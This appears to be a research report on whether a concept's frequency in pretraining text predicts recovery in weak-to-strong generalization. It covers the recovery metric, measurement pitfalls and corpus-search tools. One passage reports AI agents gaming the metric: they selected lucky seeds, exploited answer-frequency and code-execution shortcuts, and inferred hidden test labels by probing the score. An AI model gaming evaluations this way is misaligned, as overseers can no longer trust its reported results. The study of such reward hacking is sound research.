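# Testing whether a concept's frequency in pretraining text predicts weak-to-strong recovery

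## The weak-to-strong setup and the prevalence hypothesis

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable language model to outperform a less capable one after learning a task from the weaker model's answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named and measured the effect at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted a present-day stand-in for the problem they expected people to face later, of supervising AI systems that understand more than they do. The stronger model's gain varies widely from task to task, and it is not yet known why. One possible explanation is that the stronger model had already learned the relevant concept from its pretraining text. If so, it should gain most on tasks whose concepts are common in that text. This prediction is called the prevalence hypothesis, where prevalence means how often a concept occurs in the text under a stated counting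 rule.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. Developers feed it an enormous collection of text, called the corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. Nobody marks which passages are true, kind or well argued, so the model learns these distinctions only so far as they help it predict. In finetuning, which comes afterwards and is far shorter, developers train the model further on examples of one task. Each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. If the task is to judge film reviews, each example is a review labelled "positive" or "negative".

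Labels usually come from people, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably label as safe or dangerous to run. Since no such system was available to study, they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the future system.

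### Three training runs

For each task, the researchers trained three models. The first, the weak supervisor, was a small pretrained model finetuned on correct labels. Its predictions on examples it had not trained on, including its mistakes, became the weak labels. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and collected its predictions on the other. They kept related examples, such as two built on the same question, in the same half. Otherwise the supervisor would have already seen some of the answers, and its labels would have made it look more capable than it was.

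Next they finetuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels to produce the strong student. Finally they finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels for the same task. This is the strong ceiling, which represents what the large model can do with good supervision. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared a pretraining dataset, but the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

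The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which is called recovery from here on:

recovery = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the strong student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so recovery is 12/20 = 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a recovery of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Any performance score can replace accuracy. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment, used the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The ratio gets noisy when supervisor and ceiling score nearly the same.

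Recovery above zero needs explaining, because finetuning rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues pointed out that with unlimited data the student should learn to imitate the labels perfectly, which would give it a score of 60% in the example above. The extra 12 points must come from something other than copying the labels. Some may arise because the student can average out label errors that follow no pattern. The other obvious possible source is pretraining.

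### How recovery differed by setting

The 2023 experiments covered three settings. One used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of short texts. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with a balanced mix of answers, so that guessing scores 50%. In this setting, recovery exceeded 20% even with a tiny supervisor and a very large student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. Recovery rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

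On chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best move in a given position, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with supervisors nearer the student's size. For a given supervisor, recovery fell as the student got larger, whereas on language tasks it rose.

Results were worst on reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train assistants. On the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT, recovery was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

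These figures come from plain finetuning. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though on some datasets it did little or made recovery worse. Recovery therefore depends on the method as well as the task, so comparisons between tasks are meaningful only when the method is the same.

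Better methods have since raised recovery, but it still varies between tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a recovery of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for improvements and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the same work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, attributes that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's unaided answers, which were much weaker on code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and gained half a point, which is within the noise. There, too, the model's own preferences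 between replies were too weak a signal to correct the labels, though the researchers suspected that they had failed to elicit those preferences. Both results fit the view that recovery depends on what the strong model already has, but neither experiment counted anything in the pretraining text.

Burns and colleagues left the variation as an open problem. Their questions for future work included why results were so much better on language tasks than on reward modelling, and what makes a concept easy or hard to elicit from a model that has already learned it.

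### Salience and leakage

Burns and colleagues argued that the method works by eliciting what the strong model already knows. In their example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of the distinctions the model can already draw is the wanted one, and a rough indication may be enough. They described a concept that can be elicited this way as "salient" to the strong model, but admitted that they lacked a good definition of the word. In this report, salience means how readily a researcher can draw a concept out of a pretrained model. One way to measure it is with a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations without changing the model.

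*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses no outside labels. It searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, on the theory that such a set will follow a single concept the model already has. The method matched training on correct labels on a test of common misconceptions and on checking solutions to maths problems. The researchers then built a case in which the concept was not salient. They assembled pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. On these pairs, the method did no better than guessing.

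The word "sun" is common in English, but text that treats a mention of the sun as the mark of a good poem must be rare, so a plain word count would have given the wrong answer in this case. The example is limited evidence about recovery, because even poor labels would have provided some hint that the sun mattered.

Burns and colleagues also warned that their results may be too optimistic because the pretraining corpus already shows people doing many of the test tasks well, a problem they called pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in one of the 22 datasets, for example, very probably appear in the corpus in some form. This may make it artificially easy for the strong student to reach human-level performance. The corpus would contain no such examples of a future system's superhuman knowledge, so weak labels might elicit that knowledge less well. If we extend their warning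 to differences between tasks, it predicts more recovery where the corpus contains more of the wanted behaviour.

They also ran an experiment that counts against the strictest version of the prevalence hypothesis. The strong students were two image models pretrained without classification labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, a much older image classifier. Recovery was 58% with one student and 42% with the other. Weak labels can evidently draw out a distinction that was never labeled in pretraining. But the students had seen many pictures, so the experiment doesn't test whether they needed exposure to the subject matter. The chess setting is similarly ambiguous. The pretraining data included games by players above a fairly high rating, though those games record the moves people made, which were often not the best ones. Whether the concept "best move" was common in that data depends on what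 counts as an example of it.

A forum post from late 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, assumes the informal explanation is correct and derives two consequences. If the student moves toward the closest match in its pretraining corpus, its performance should peak at roughly the best the corpus contains, which in many fields means top human performance. And if the corpus also contained a lot of the weak supervisor's output, imitating the supervisor would become the easy solution and recovery would fall. Burns and colleagues had a related worry about future models, which will have been trained on enough human text to predict human mistakes very well. Pretraining text can also make the wrong concept salient, which the simple form of the hypothesis doesn't account for.

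### The hypothesis in two premises

The argument from prevalence to recovery has two steps:

1. Prevalence produces salience: the more often a concept occurs in the pretraining corpus, the more readily one can draw it out of the model.
2. Salience produces recovery: the more readily one can draw a concept out of the strong model, the more of the gap the strong student closes when it learns from weak labels.

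Tasks built on prevalent concepts should therefore show higher recovery, other things being equal. The hypothesis is appealing partly because a developer with access to the corpus could estimate prevalence without correct labels. Measuring recovery requires those labels to establish the strong ceiling, and nobody has them in the situations that motivate this research.

Showing that prevalence predicts salience and that salience predicts recovery would not establish that prevalence predicts recovery. If each of the first two correlations were 0.5 across a set of tasks, the correlation between prevalence and recovery could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the first two add up to more than 1, which for equal correlations means each must exceed about 0.71. The recovery ratio can also hide an effect of prevalence, because the weak supervisor has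 usually been trained on similar text and may benefit from a common concept too. If prevalence raised all three scores in the earlier example by 5 points, to 65, 77 and 85, recovery would still be 0.6.

The hypothesis matters most for traits such as honesty and harmlessness, which people may have to teach with imperfect labels because they cannot check everything a more capable system says or does. People have written a lot about both traits, which would be encouraging if prevalence drives recovery. They have written much less about what honesty requires of a system that knows more than its questioner, so weak labels might be least effective at teaching that part of honesty.

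As of December 2026, no published study has compared a concept's frequency in a pretraining corpus with recovery from weak labels. Outsiders cannot work out the relationship from the 2023 results, because OpenAI has not released the GPT-4 corpus and Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers in random order. The nearest studies each cover part of the comparison. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) related corpus counts to how models represent facts, but did not use weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked weak-to-strong performance across hundreds of checkpoints (saved copies of a model from points during pretraining). This varies how much text the model has read, but not how common a given concept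 is in that text.

Three other papers connect corpus content to behaviour but don't include a weak supervisor. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) studies the popularity of the facts used in finetuning, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies added text about how AI systems behave, and *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies how word frequencies shape the course of learning. Two more papers look for predictors of weak-to-strong gains, but not in pretraining text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how similar the supervisor and student are before training, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* counts the finetuning examples that combine a pattern the weak model can learn with one that only the strong model can.

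## How recovery is measured and when the measure misleads

Recovery can go up or down when a concept's prevalence raises the supervisor, student and ceiling scores by different amounts, but it stays the same when all three rise by the same amount.

### How prevalence changes each score

On a task about a rare concept, the weak supervisor might score 60%, the strong student 66% and the strong ceiling 75%. Recovery is then (66 − 60)/(75 − 60) = 0.4. If all three scores are 15 points higher on an otherwise similar task about a common concept, recovery is still 0.4.

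Similar rises are plausible even when the supervisor and student come from different developers. Both models learn largely from the public web, so a concept common in one model's corpus is usually common in the other's.

Rearranging the definition of recovery, R, shows what has to happen for it to rise:

student = (1 − R) × weak + R × ceiling

Recovery is the student's position between the other two scores. If prevalence adds *a* points to the supervisor, *b* to the student and *d* to the ceiling, recovery rises only when *b* is greater than (1 − R) × *a* + R × *d*. Starting from a recovery of 0.4, the student's improvement must exceed 60% of the supervisor's plus 40% of the ceiling's. These invented cases all start from the rare concept above:

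| Effect of prevalence | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Student minus weak | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rare concept) | 60 | 66 | 75 | 6 | 0.40 |
| All three improve equally | 75 | 81 | 90 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Student improves most | 60 | 74 | 80 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Supervisor improves most | 70 | 72 | 78 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling improves most | 60 | 70 | 90 | 10 | 0.33 |

The hypothesis predicts the third row, where the strong model learned the concept in pretraining but the supervisor was too small to do so. The ceiling changes little, because correct labels would have taught the strong model even a rare concept. The fourth row is just as easy to imagine. If a large model can learn a concept from a few documents and a small one needs many, extra text mostly helps the supervisor. Recovery then falls even though the student scores 6 points higher than it did on the rare concept. In the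 last row, pretraining supplied knowledge that correct labels draw out fully and weak labels only partly, so recovery falls even though the student beats its supervisor by a wider margin.

Yao and colleagues kept the weak supervisor fixed while they varied the strong model's pretraining. They took 154 checkpoints of one model and 317 of another, each with about 7 billion parameters, and trained them on labels from models with about 1 billion. They plotted the student's accuracy, averaged over five runs, instead of its recovery. Accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose, and finally fluctuated around a plateau. Because the supervisor was fixed, it cannot have caused the rise. But more pretraining can also raise the ceiling, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how recovery changed.

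### Measurement error and small gaps

Test sets are finite and finetuning involves chance, so each of the three scores contains some error. For small errors, the resulting error in recovery is approximately

(student error − R × ceiling error − (1 − R) × weak error) / (ceiling − weak)

If the three errors are independent, with standard deviations σ_s, σ_c and σ_w, their squares add:

variance of R ≈ [σ_s² + R²σ_c² + (1 − R)²σ_w²] / (ceiling − weak)²

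A test of about 1,900 questions gives a standard error of one point at 75% accuracy. If all three scores have that error, a recovery of 0.6 on a 20-point gap has a standard error of about 0.06. For a recovery of 0.75 on a 4-point gap, the standard error is about 0.32, so a repeat of the experiment could easily give 0.4 or 1.1. The approximation behind these standard errors is also unreliable when the gap is that small, because the measured gap has a standard error of 1.4 points. About one time in sixty, it would come out below one point, and recovery could then take almost any value.

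All three models usually answer the same test questions, which reduces the error in the ratio. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all three scores together, and an equal shift in all three cancels out of the ratio. If the errors are equal in size and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance is (1 − *r*) times the figure for independent errors. With *r* = 0.5, the two standard errors fall to about 0.04 and 0.23. Researchers can avoid estimating *r* by resampling the test questions many times and recomputing all three scores on each resample.

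Repeated training runs are needed to measure how much recovery varies by chance in finetuning, because resampling questions does not capture that variation. Wen and colleagues found that their AI agents sometimes exploited it by training models with many random seeds, keeping the one with the best test score and using it to train the next generation. Some of the recovery an agent gains this way comes from selecting a lucky run.

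EleutherAI found the extreme case of a small gap when it repeated the OpenAI experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, including the original 22. On four datasets (three on ethics and one of science questions), all three models scored above 0.999 out of 1. There was no gap to recover, so the researchers dropped them. Recovery was positive on the other 21, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or data, but its size varied greatly between datasets, as it had at OpenAI. In side experiments with simple classifiers trained on the strong model's activations, a few recovery values were so low that the researchers cut them off the graph.

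Dropping those four datasets was reasonable, but doing the same in a test of prevalence could bias the sample. A task that a half-billion-parameter model can master quite likely involves a common concept, so excluding such tasks would remove some of the high-prevalence concepts.

### The weak score appears twice

Regressing recovery on the weak supervisor's accuracy can mislead, because that accuracy appears in both the numerator and the denominator of recovery. The problem arises when a researcher tests whether better supervisors produce better recovery, or adjusts for supervisor accuracy when testing whether prevalence predicts recovery.

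Suppose the ceiling is always 90% and the student always beats its supervisor by 4 points. With supervisors at 60%, 70% and 80%, recovery is 0.13, 0.20 and 0.40. It seems to improve with better supervisors, although the gain is the same. Now suppose the student reaches 84% with all three supervisors. Recovery is then 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, so it seems to worsen with better supervisors, although the student's accuracy is the same.

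Measurement error also biases recovery. If chance raises the supervisor's test score by one point, measured recovery falls by (1 − R) divided by the gap, which is 0.02 for the 20-point gap above and 0.06 for the 4-point gap. Random error in the weak score therefore tends to create a negative relationship between weak accuracy and measured recovery. Measuring weak accuracy on one half of the test set and recovery on the other half removes the part of this bias that comes from sampling questions, but it doesn't remove the effect of the arithmetic in the previous paragraph.

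Physics teachers often measure a course by its normalized gain, which *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) defines as the rise in the average test score divided by the rise that was still possible. This is the recovery formula with the ceiling fixed at 100%. According to *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), the measure is biased towards groups that start with higher scores, which puts students from underrepresented backgrounds at a disadvantage. The paper favours Cohen's d, the gain divided by the spread of the students' scores.

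Published weak-to-strong results follow no single pattern. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student with two different supervisors. On science questions, the student gained 13.2 points over the weaker supervisor and 4.3 over the better one, but recovery was almost identical at 0.46 and 0.45. On a reading comprehension dataset, recovery was 0.21 with both supervisors, but on yes-or-no questions about short passages, it rose from 0.04 to 0.18 with the better one.

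This matters for the prevalence hypothesis because supervisors are probably more accurate on common concepts. Prevalence could then correlate with recovery just because weak accuracy is part of the recovery formula, even if common concepts were no easier to elicit. Controlling for weak accuracy in the regression would not fully solve this, since weak accuracy is partly an effect of prevalence and errors in measuring it also affect measured recovery.

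### Students outside the expected range

Recovery is easiest to interpret when the student starts below its supervisor and ends below the ceiling. Neither is guaranteed.

Both the weak supervisor and the student can outscore the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats recovery as invalid when the weak supervisor does so, and for one pair of models leaves it blank on two of four datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained with one method scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling when the test data resembled the training data.

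One reason the measure can mislead is that the supervisor may know things that the strong model does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* breaks down test items by which models answered them correctly. On items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it must have learned some of this from the supervisor. The paper proposes a higher ceiling that also counts the items only the supervisor got right. Calculated from the paper's average scores, recovery is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

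The choice of training data for the ceiling matters too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested its reward models on unfamiliar preference data, where the best method's students scored 5.45 points below models trained on correct labels for that data. Models trained on correct labels from the original data also fell short, by 5.22 points, so nearly all of the students' shortfall came from the change of data rather than the weak labels.

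The recovery formula omits the strong model's score before finetuning. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model gets 76% when researchers simply ask it the questions. If finetuning on weak labels lowers the strong model's score to 72%, recovery is 0.6 even though the labels did harm. Burns and colleagues saw something like this in chess, where students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models without any finetuning. The strong model is more likely to start with a high score when the concept is common, so a test of prevalence should record its score before finetuning for every task.

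A recovery near 1, like the 0.97 that Anthropic's AI agents reached, also needs checking. Wen and colleagues found that agents could raise the score in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some even worked out the correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the reported recovery rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Plain finetuning is a better basis for studying prevalence, because a recovery of 0.97, even if reached legitimately, leaves almost no variation between tasks to explain.

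### When training stops

The longer a student trains on weak labels, the more of the supervisor's mistakes it can learn. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. To measure how much this reduced recovery, they picked, in hindsight, the point in training where the student did best against correct labels. Compared with the end of training, recovery at that point was about 5 percentage points higher on reward modelling and 15 points higher on the language tasks. On the language tasks, it was also 10 points higher than at the point where the student best matched held-out weak labels.

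Nobody could use this method in practice, because it needs correct labels. The researchers also noted that picking the best of several noisy scores slightly exaggerates the benefit. Even so, a 15-point gain is large when typical recovery on these tasks was about 50%.

The stopping rule also differed between settings. Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training on the language tasks but did not stop early on chess, which may explain some of the difference in recovery between the two. Recovery on reward modelling rose from roughly 10% to about 30–40% when they combined stopping at the best moment with first training the student on the text of the chatbot replies, without the preferences. That is close to the other two settings, so the initially low recovery on reward modelling depends at least partly on how they trained the student.

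Theoretical results also suggest that recovery depends on when the student stops training. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. If the student trains indefinitely, it ends up with exactly the supervisor's error, so recovery is zero. If it stops at the right time, its error can fall as low as the square of the supervisor's, for instance 0.01 when the supervisor's is 0.1, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The right time depends on what the student is learning, so when a task combines simple and complex patterns, the best time for one may not be the best for the other. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied another kind of network and also found that, when data were plentiful, further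 training could undo early gains.

The students in Oliveira and Paquette's analysis had no pretraining, so positive recovery is not in itself evidence that a model already knew the concept. Their result also suggests how recovery could correlate misleadingly with prevalence. If students learn common concepts faster, a fixed amount of finetuning will end at a different stage of learning for common concepts than for rare ones. A study should use the same stopping rule for every task, based on held-out weak labels, as EleutherAI did, and save scores throughout training to check whether the ranking of tasks depends on when training ended.

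### Choosing a main outcome

Given these problems, some researchers use other measures. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies mainly on test accuracy because the differences in recovery between its supervisors were not informative. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies the squared difference between the student's and the ceiling model's predictions, which does not include the weak score. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a ratio that compares the student's error with that of a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels. This ratio helps in deciding whether weak labels are worth using, but it does not explain why they work better on some tasks.

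The simplest alternative is the raw gain, the student's score minus the supervisor's. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, the gain has a standard error of 1.4 points, however small the gap between supervisor and ceiling. But a small gap leaves little to gain, as when the supervisor is at 88% and the ceiling at 90%. Common concepts may often have small gaps, and raw gain would then make them look hard to elicit. On Lang and colleagues' science questions, the student closed the same share of the gap with both supervisors, but its raw gain was three times as large with the weaker one.

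Another option is the student's accuracy on the items its supervisor got wrong, which can differ between students with the same recovery. Suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right and the student gets 72. The student may have corrected 12 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 20 and missed 8 questions the supervisor got right. On yes-or-no questions, a student that guessed at random would correct about half of the mistakes, so a report must also give the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student kept. *Great Models Think Alike* uses only the supervisor's mistakes on items the ceiling model got right, and its students got 71.9% of those items right. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

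This measure can be much more precise when the gap is small. A 2,000-question test with a 4-point gap might have 180 items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 for recovery. But the items change with the supervisor. If a common concept makes the supervisor better, its remaining mistakes will tend to be on the hardest questions, or on questions whose official answer is wrong. The student could then correct a smaller share even if the weak labels worked just as well.

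For comparing tasks, recovery is still the best main outcome, because the hypothesis concerns the share of the available improvement that weak labels deliver. But a plain average across tasks gives too much influence to those with small gaps. If a student closes 12 points of a 20-point gap on one task and none of a 2-point gap on another, its average recovery is 0.3, although it closed 12 of the 22 points available. The variance formula suggests weighting each task by the square of its gap, so that a 4-point gap counts one twenty-fifth as much as a 20-point gap. The same weighting follows from an ordinary regression that avoids division altogether:

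student − weak = (A + B × prevalence) × (ceiling − weak)

Here B is the change in recovery per unit of prevalence. Tasks that every model gets nearly perfect can stay in the dataset because they have almost no influence. If one or two tasks with very large gaps dominate the result, the researcher can cap their weights. The weak score still appears on both sides, but an error of a point or so matters little when most of the gaps are large.

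Accuracy on the supervisor's mistakes is the most useful secondary outcome. Studies should also publish all three scores for every task, along with the strong model's score before finetuning. If recovery doesn't change with prevalence, readers need these scores to tell whether prevalence had no effect or raised every score by, for example, 15 points.

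## What counts as prevalence and how to search a corpus for it

Recovery has a formula, but prevalence does not, and "how often a concept occurs" can mean at least five different things. A researcher could count mentions of a word, places where two terms appear close together (co-occurrences), documents about a topic, demonstrations of someone doing the task, or explicit statements of the rule. For a task about film reviews and a task about harmful advice, these would include:

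| Quantity | Film reviews | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a word | "positive" | "harmful" |
| Co-occurrence of two terms | "film" near "excellent" | "pills" near "overdose" |
| Documents about the topic | an essay on film criticism | a news report about a poisoning |
| Demonstrations of the task | a review followed by its star rating | bad medical advice, then a reply explaining the danger |
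| Statements of the rule | "Five stars means the reviewer loved it" | "Advice is harmful if following it could injure someone" |

These counts can differ greatly for the same task. For example, the web has many reviews with star ratings but few explanations of what the stars mean.

Demonstrations are the best primary measure, because a model learns a distinction only to the extent that it helps predict the next word. To predict the number of stars after a review, the model must judge whether the reviewer liked the film. Predicting the text of a dictionary entry for "positive" doesn't require that judgment. The other four quantities are mostly substitutes that are easier to count.

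Even a complete count of demonstrations would underestimate the concept's prevalence. Keeping track of the reviewer's opinion also helps a model predict the text of a review without a rating, since someone who calls the plot dull is unlikely to recommend the film in the last paragraph. Nobody has a way to count every place in a corpus where a distinction helps with prediction.

### Hard cases

Counting the word "true" is a poor way to measure how often a corpus demonstrates the concept of truth. The word appears in phrases like "true crime" and "a dream come true", while most true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", don't contain it. Counting true sentences is also a poor measure, because a corpus made up entirely of them would give a model no practice in telling true from false. Passages that judge specific claims are better demonstrations, such as fact-checks that quote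 a claim and give a verdict, or exam answers with the teacher's marks.

Text that does harm also differs from text that names or condemns it. A scam email does harm without mentioning it, and a news report about the scam names the harm. A warning that quotes the email and explains how it cheats people demonstrates the judgement that a harmlessness task requires. A search for the word "scam" would find the report and the warning but probably miss the email. Removing scam emails from the corpus but keeping the warnings would reduce the amount of harmful text without changing the number of demonstrations of that judgement.

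To estimate how often chess pretraining data demonstrates puzzle solving, a researcher could sample positions from the games, have a chess program find the best move in each, and count how often the player chose it. It would make sense to use only positions where one move is much better than the rest, as in most puzzles. Counting whole games instead would overstate the number of demonstrations, because even the players in OpenAI's pretraining data, who were rated 1800 or higher (a strong club standard), often missed the best move. Counting only published puzzles would leave out all the games in which a player found the winning move.

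Even a dataset's name can be a misleading search term. One of the ethics datasets is named Deontology, after the branch of moral philosophy concerned with duties. The prompt that Burns and colleagues wrote for it presents a situation or request followed by an excuse, and asks whether the excuse is valid. A search for "deontology" would find philosophy essays, which rarely judge excuses, and would miss an online discussion about whether someone had a good reason to skip a wedding if nobody in it used the word.

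### How infini-gram counts a phrase

Counting fixed phrases is fast even in very large corpora. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built *Infini-gram*, a search engine that counts phrases of any length in trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. Older systems stored a table of every short phrase and its count, usually only up to five tokens because the tables grow so quickly with phrase length. Even a five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes.

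Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. Take a corpus of seven words:

*the good film beat the good book*

Number the words from 0 to 6. Each position starts a suffix, which is the text from that word to the end. The program sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores their starting positions:

| Row | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
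|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | beat the good book |
| 2 | 6 | book |
| 3 | 2 | film beat the good book |
| 4 | 5 | good book |
| 5 | 1 | good film beat the good book |
| 6 | 4 | the good book |
| 7 | 0 | the good film beat the good book |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in neighbouring rows, just as a dictionary puts all words beginning with "pre" together. The program counts "the good" by finding the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 6 and 7, so the count is 2. Only row 5 begins with "good film", so that count is 1.

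The program looks at the middle row of the list, checks whether the phrase would come before or after it, discards the other half and repeats. With a trillion rows, it needs about 40 such steps to find each end of the block.

The real index works the same way, but it sorts numerical codes for tokens instead of words. It uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues built the index in about two days on one machine. Counting a phrase then takes about 20 milliseconds, whether it has five tokens or a thousand. Researchers can also use the stored positions to find the original documents and read the matches.

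### What an exact search misses

The count covers only the exact wording. A search for "good film" would miss "great film", the French "bon film" and a page of praise that uses neither word. It would also count "not a good film" as a match.

Small formatting differences can also hide copies from an exact search, so Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, treated every exact count as a minimum. A curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to prevent a match. When he searched for increasingly long passages from famous novels, most kept the same count up to 40 words. A few counts fell roughly tenfold after about 25 words, and one fell to zero within ten words. A typical 140-word paragraph returned no matches, although the corpus contained many copies of the book.

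A zero can also mean that the search failed. Nik Khah began each batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which the corpus certainly contains, and rejected the batch if that search returned zero. Searches for two terms together can fail even when the system is working. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* guide, the public service looks for terms within 100 tokens of each other by default, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks only a random subset and estimates the rest. It may then return zero for a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil". A researcher who overlooked the label "approximate" on such a result could classify a very common pair as absent.

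### Larger indexes and looser matching

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made it practical to search more text. Its index compresses the text, keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recalculates the others when needed. It is 44% the size of the original text, while an ordinary suffix-array index is several times larger than the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes, and the indexes listed in the tool's *API Endpoint* guide have since grown to cover about 83, including seven monthly web crawls from 2025. Searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds for very long phrases, and are case-sensitive. Searching for two terms near each other is impractical, so the original infini-gram is still better for co-occurrence.

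Other tools can find phrases worded differently from the query. *SoftMatcha* (2025) represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts, and finds phrases whose words are close to those in the query. It searched collections of billions of words and found harmful passages in English and Japanese Wikipedia that matched a query in meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 1.4 trillion tokens and allowed for extra or missing words. In tests, 95% of its searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

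In one of their examples, an exact search for "olympics gold medalist" would find 838 matches in the corpus but miss 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist". However, the program rated "olympics silver medalist" as closer to the query than "olympic gold medallist", which differs from the query only in form. Any threshold loose enough to include "olympic gold medallist" would therefore also include the wrong medal. This could be a serious problem for a concept like honesty, since "honest" and "dishonest" occur in similar contexts and are likely to have similar vectors. The program also compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." to "United States".

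### Counting two terms together

Researchers usually estimate how often a corpus states a fact by counting how often the fact's two main terms appear together. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that count the documents containing both terms in ten corpora. Like the index of a book, their search index lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents that mention both Paris and France, the program looks for documents that are on both words' lists.

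Whole-document counts ignore the distance between the terms. The longest document in two of the ten corpora is a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social sciences. Almost any two common words would count as co-occurring in it. Developers cut the corpus into fixed-length sequences for training, so a model never processes that much text at once.

Merullo and colleagues therefore wrote Batch Search, which counts a pair of terms only if both appear in the same training sequence. It searched for about 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, and took about a day on 900 processors. Because it follows the training order, it can also give the count up to any checkpoint, which an index of the finished corpus can't do.

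The two methods agreed closely on the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied. The correlation was 0.99 and the slope was 0.94, so 100 additional co-occurrences in whole documents corresponded to about 94 in training sequences. Either method will do for ranking facts about well-known people and places. Agreement might be worse for terms that appear mainly in long documents such as books and court judgments.

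How well co-occurrence substitutes for a statement depends on the concept. Merullo and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that it works well for simple facts, and their counts predicted how clearly a model represents such facts. They were less confident about commonsense knowledge. For example, how often "researching history" appears with "historian" is a poor measure of how much text would teach a model what historians do.

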